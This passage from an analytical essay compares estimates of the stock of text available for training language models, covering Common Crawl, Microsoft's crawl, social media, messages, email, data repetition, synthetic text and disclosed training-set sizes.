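- books: 40 million × 64,000 words ≈ 2.6 trillion words
- academic articles: 114 million × 6,000 words ≈ 0.7 trillion words

These add up to about 6T tokens, less than half of what Meta had already used for Llama 3. The figures for books and articles are close to Cummins's for Google Books and academic work. The mistake is in the web figure, because 3 billion pages is about the size of one monthly crawl, not the whole archive. Common Crawl's February 2025 crawl had 2.6 billion pages. *Expansive Landscape of LLM Training Data* suggests that code, social media and the rest of the web would multiply the total a hundredfold, but gives no calculation.

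### The forecast

Cummins noted that training sets had grown about tenfold with each generation of models. Ten times Llama 3's 15T tokens is 150T, which is within his limit for public text, but another tenfold increase would bring the total to 1,500T, far beyond that limit. He concluded that developers might build GPT-5 mostly by collecting more text, but that a GPT-6-level model would need synthetic data (text written by models) or some other new idea.

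The forecast assumes that companies will not train on private text and that better models need more data. It leaves out deliberate repetition, which could in principle fill some of the gap. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, nine or ten passes over 200T unique tokens would be equivalent to training on 1,500T unique tokens. But if the web holds at most 55T after deduplication, repetition could not raise its equivalent above about 880T. The duplicates in FineWeb therefore support the forecast more strongly than Cummins's own totals do.

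The growth rate has held up less well. Meta's training sets grew about eightfold in one generation, from 1.8T tokens for Llama 2 to 15T for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For later models, growth can be checked only where developers publish the size of their training sets. Lockwood, who keeps a list of such sizes, gives 36T for Alibaba's Qwen-3-max, or 2.4 times Llama 3's training set, and Thompson gives 28T for a small model that Liquid AI released in April 2026. If each generation grew 2.4-fold, training sets would pass 150T in the third generation after Llama 3, while Cummins expected them to reach that size in the first.

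## The estimates in the same units, and against datasets built since

Epoch's headline figure of 300T tokens is up to three times Educating Silicon's limit of 100T to 200T, but they measure different things. Epoch's is an effective stock, while Educating Silicon's is meant as a count of good text before any deliberate repetition. An empty cell in this table means the author gives no such figure.

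| | Raw stock | Quality-filtered stock | Effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2022 paper | 90T to 90,000T | 11T (6T to 21T) | |
| Villalobos and colleagues, Common Crawl | 130T (100T to 260T) | | |
| Villalobos and colleagues, indexed web | 510T (130T to 2,100T) | 100T (50T to 200T) | 400T |
| Epoch's website summary, 2024 | | | 300T (100T to 1,000T) |
| Educating Silicon, Common Crawl | at least 100T | 33T, with copies | |
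| Educating Silicon, public text | | 100T to 200T, with copies | |
| *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* | | 100T | 2,000T |
| Nesov, December 2024 | | 50T | 250T to 750T |

Nesov and the *Musings* post count every pass in full, so their effective figures are too high by Epoch's standard. nostalgebraist's limit implies only 2T to 8T of good text.

Without repetition, Epoch's estimate is about 100T, and its range of 50T to 200T covers all of Educating Silicon's. The two agree partly by accident, because Cummins's web figures include FineWeb's duplicates. Without the duplicates, those figures come to 20T to 55T, compared with Epoch's 100T. Most of that gap comes from filtering. Epoch's central assumption is that a fifth of Common Crawl's 130T, or 26T, remains after filtering, while Cummins's figure without duplicates is 7T to 9T, about 6%.

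The two estimates are not fully independent. Both start from Common Crawl and scale it up to roughly the size of a search engine's index, although Epoch estimated the scaling factor from search results and Cummins guessed his. The filtered datasets behind both estimates, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, also come from Common Crawl. If Common Crawl represents the web badly, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

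### Social media, messages and email

Epoch and Cummins also estimated how much text people have written on social media and in private. Both published their inputs, but some of the totals Epoch reports don't match its inputs. The last column shows Epoch's totals recalculated from those inputs, with email extended from one year to five to match Cummins.

| | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon | Epoch's inputs, recalculated |
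|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100T | 140T | 68T |
| Twitter | 17T | 11T | 12T |
| Instant messages | over 1,000T | 650T | about 1,600T |
| Email | 625T | 1,200T | about 3,100T |

For Facebook, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 3 billion users each write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month:

3 billion × 190 tokens × 12 months ≈ 6.8T tokens a year

Epoch rounded its yearly figure up to 10T and multiplied by ten years. Cummins started from Facebook's statement that it had 2 trillion searchable posts in 2015, extended this to 6 trillion by 2024, and multiplied by 17.5 words per post. The totals are similar, but Cummins's posting rate of 0.9 posts per user per day is 27 times Epoch's. Epoch makes up most of the difference by assuming longer posts and more users, and by including comments, which Cummins probably left out. Cummins's rate has better support because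 it comes from Facebook's own count. His total also fits Mark Zuckerberg's reported boast that Meta's user data is larger than all of Common Crawl.

The Twitter estimates are closer than they seem. Epoch's inputs are 300 million users, 1.3 posts a day each and 7 tokens a post, which give 1T tokens a year, although the paper reports 1.5T. Over 12 years, that is 12T. Cummins counted 375 million tweets a day, excluding bots, at about 8 tokens each for ten years, which gives about 11T. Both totals may be low, since the tweets in Cummins's own feed were more than five times as long.

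For instant messages, both assumed that people send about 100 billion a day. Epoch's source gives an average of 5.66 words, which Villalobos and colleagues converted to 4.5 tokens. They multiplied by 0.8 where they should have divided, because a token is 0.8 of a word, and the correct figure is about 7. The rest of the gap comes from how long companies keep messages:

- Epoch: 165T tokens a year, so a stock of over 1,000T needs at least six years of messages
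- Educating Silicon: 285T tokens a year × 3 years × 75% stored ≈ 640T

Correcting Epoch's conversion therefore widens the gap. Neither has direct evidence on how long companies keep messages.

With email, Epoch's figure is one year's flow and Cummins's is five years' stock:

- Epoch: 100 trillion emails a year × 10% unique × 50 words = 500 trillion words, or 625T tokens
- Educating Silicon: 0.5 trillion words a day × 365 days × 5 years ≈ 900 trillion words, or 1,200T tokens

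Cummins's total is twice Epoch's, but Epoch's estimate for a single year is 2.6 times his. Epoch assumed that people write about 27 billion different emails a day. Cummins, who deducted more for spam and multiple recipients, assumed 11 billion.

Epoch also estimated the text on all closed platforms by dividing each platform's stock by its share of web traffic. This gives 3,000T using Facebook's numbers and 140T using Reddit's, and Epoch used an average of 760T. Adding closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000T, compared with Cummins's 2,000T for all text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using even all of this text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They also doubted that developers could use it, because of privacy law, lower quality and the number of companies that hold it.

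### Common Crawl, measured

DCLM-Pool, an unfiltered collection that Li and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl in 2024, has 240T tokens. That fits Cummins's "at least 100 trillion" and is almost twice Epoch's 130T, but Epoch counted each address once, while DCLM-Pool includes repeated captures of the same page. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a language model, describes starting with about 300 billion Common Crawl pages and keeping only the latest version from each address, which left about 100 billion. If DCLM-Pool repeats pages at the same rate, it has about 80T tokens when each address is counted once, which is less than Epoch's estimate.

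Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) has 24T tokens from 23.6 billion Common Crawl documents after deduplication. This is close to the 26T that Epoch's method gives for good text in Common Crawl, but Essential-Web still contains ads and product listings, which users can filter out with the dataset's labels. DCLM-Baseline keeps only the best tenth of the documents that pass deduplication and basic filters. It has 3.6T tokens, about as many as FineWeb has once duplicates are removed. So the amount of good text in Common Crawl depends mostly on the filter.

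Essential-Web's documents average about 1,000 tokens, while Epoch's inputs imply 1,750 tokens per page. Epoch's page sizes probably include menus and other repeated text that extraction programs remove. Many pages also have little text to extract. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that only 58% of Common Crawl's page captures yield at least 500 characters of clean text.

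### Microsoft's crawl

Microsoft has also published figures for its own crawl, which is a better test of how much text lies outside Common Crawl. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) names the crawler as Bingbot, which also collects pages for the Bing search engine. According to Microsoft AI, the number of pages fell at each step of cleaning:

- crawled: 1.2 trillion
- after removing adult content, blocked sites and pages against company policy: 794 billion
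- after removing exact copies: 423 billion
- after removing near-copies: 190 billion, of which 73 billion are in English

Common Crawl supplied another 24 billion, for a total of 214 billion distinct pages. This is close to Epoch's 250 billion for Google's index, if Google leaves out most duplicates. Epoch's page count is therefore better supported than its page length. At 1,000 tokens a page, 214 billion pages contain about 210T tokens, and keeping 20% leaves about 43T tokens of good text instead of 100T.

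Cummins guesses that the web outside Common Crawl has two to five times as much good text as Common Crawl itself, which looks too high. After quality filtering, Microsoft kept 4.6 billion general English pages from its own crawl and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl. Some of the 4.6 billion may also be in Common Crawl, so there are at most 1.6 times as many filtered pages outside it as inside. Applying that ratio to the 7T to 9T of good text in Common Crawl gives at most 18T to 24T for the whole web. A larger crawl could find more, and Microsoft excluded paywalled pages and sites that had opted out of training.

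Microsoft ended up with 29.2T different tokens, and trained the model on 30T:

| | Different tokens | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4T | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2T | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 0.3T | 5.3 |
| Books and journals | 0.6T | 1.7 |
| PDFs | 2.7T | 0.5 |
| General web text | 8.1T | 0.6 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1T | 0.06 |

Microsoft was short of text on particular subjects. It repeated its mathematics text five times but left almost half of its general web text and nearly all of its other multilingual text unused.

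The code figure is more than nine times Cummins's 0.8T for public code, but only about 1.3T of it is current versions of files. The rest is mainly edits and the discussions around them. Cummins estimated that all books and academic articles contain 22T tokens, while Microsoft had 0.6T, which it got through agreements with publishers and other providers. PDFs from the web, which Cummins left out of his web estimate, gave Microsoft about 3.7T tokens before it sorted some of them into other categories.

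### Training sets that developers have disclosed

Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, probably has the largest training set disclosed in 2026. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives the set's size as 45T tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company has not published how much of this is text. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Inkling lists the amount of each type as undisclosed, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* gives only "trillions of tokens". The training set of Arcee's Trinity Large had 17T tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

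Epoch's trend of 2.4-fold growth a year from 10T in 2024 would give 58T in 2026. The 36T and 40T disclosed in 2025 were above that trend, and Inkling's 45T is below it even though it includes images, audio and video. This does not show that growth has slowed at the leading companies, because the developers of the strongest models may not disclose the size of their training sets. The blogger Willison (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab does not describe Inkling as a frontier model. Essential AI reports that developers are becoming less open about their data as training sets grow.

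European disclosure rules will not settle the matter. The form Microsoft filled in before offering its model in the EU has three size ranges for text, and the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer that had used all of Epoch's 400T would tick the same box as one that had used 11T.

The disclosed sizes also reflect a choice to overtrain. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token, so its 45T training tokens come to about 1,100 per active parameter. Microsoft's model had about 860. Microsoft AI puts the compute-optimal ratio for its sparse models at 100 to 200. By that measure, both developers used several times the optimal amount of data. That range is also well above the 20 tokens per parameter that Epoch assumed. At 150, Epoch's effective stock would support a training run of only about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly an eighth of its published limit.

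### How the forecasts of scarcity have fared

Epoch's 2022 forecast gave a median date of 2024 for using up high-quality text, and it was wrong. Microsoft alone later collected 29T unique tokens under a strict filter, more than the top of Epoch's 2022 range for all such text, and did not need all of them. It is too early to judge Epoch's 2024 forecast, which has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval starting in 2026. If training sets grew from 45T at 2.4-fold a year, they would reach Epoch's 400T in early 2029. A developer with Microsoft's 29T and a fourfold gain from repetition would have about 117T of effective text, which training sets growing at the same rate would exceed in 2027.

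That fourfold gain is less certain for large models. Microsoft trained two models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on different mixtures of about 20T tokens. The model trained on more science text did better on scientific material at first, but the other overtook it midway through training. The engineers suspected that the cause was two science sources containing many near-copies. These sources made up 11.8% of the first model's mixture and 0.3% of the second's. The engineers now train on no dataset more than eight times. The result partly supports the worry that repetition helps less at scale, although the mixtures also differed in other ways.

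Very heavy repetition can make a model worse. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose. Randomly replacing 15% of the input tokens delayed the turning point to 28 passes and lowered the best loss from 4.02 to 3.84. Their model had two parameters for every token of text, so it could memorise the text far more easily than a large model trained on trillions of tokens could.

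Rewriting text with a language model may get more out of it than repeating it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of 0.4 to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. A second small model rephrased each document or turned it into another form, such as questions and answers. They rewarded this second model for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the first model had not yet learned. Rewriting was equivalent to adding 3.4 to 5.2 times as many new tokens as repetition was. On Epoch's 100T, the same gain would raise the effective stock from 400T with repetition to between 1,400T and 2,100T, but the largest experiment used 4 billion tokens of original text, 1/25,000 of Epoch's 100T.

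Some developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* reports that the makers of the dataset for Arcee's Trinity Large generated over 8T synthetic tokens, 6.5T of them web text. Up to half of the 17T training set may therefore be synthetic, although the set is barely larger than Llama 3's. Cummins expected developers to need synthetic text only after they had collected about ten times as much text as Llama 3 used. Arcee's case suggests that developers adopt synthetic text for its quality before they run out of other text. Microsoft, by contrast, used no synthetic text in pretraining.

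Companies are also buying old printed books. *Old books are now prime AI training data* (Toohey, 2026) summarises a report by the news site 404 Media on ISBNdb, a firm that offers AI developers scans of 1,000 to 1 million books printed before 2022. One bookseller's weekly sales rose from about 20 books to hundreds. Willison describes how 404 Media hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books and traced it to an Amazon site in Las Vegas that scans books and destroys them. At Cummins's 120,000 tokens a book, a million books contain 0.12T tokens, or 0.4% of what Microsoft collected. Buyers who pay high prices for so little text probably want good writing that they can be sure people wrote.

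Chinese developers report a shortage of text in their own language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) gives Chinese 1.3% of web content and English nearly half. If Chinese also made up 1.3% of Epoch's 100T, there would be only 1.3T tokens of good Chinese text on the indexed web. The true amount is probably higher, since Microsoft reports that many of the largest sites in its crawl are Chinese or Japanese. Much more is on social platforms, though WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. Cummins estimated 38T tokens for Weibo alone, before any filtering. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build training datasets by 2028. The plan covers fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare, so it may add little general Chinese text.
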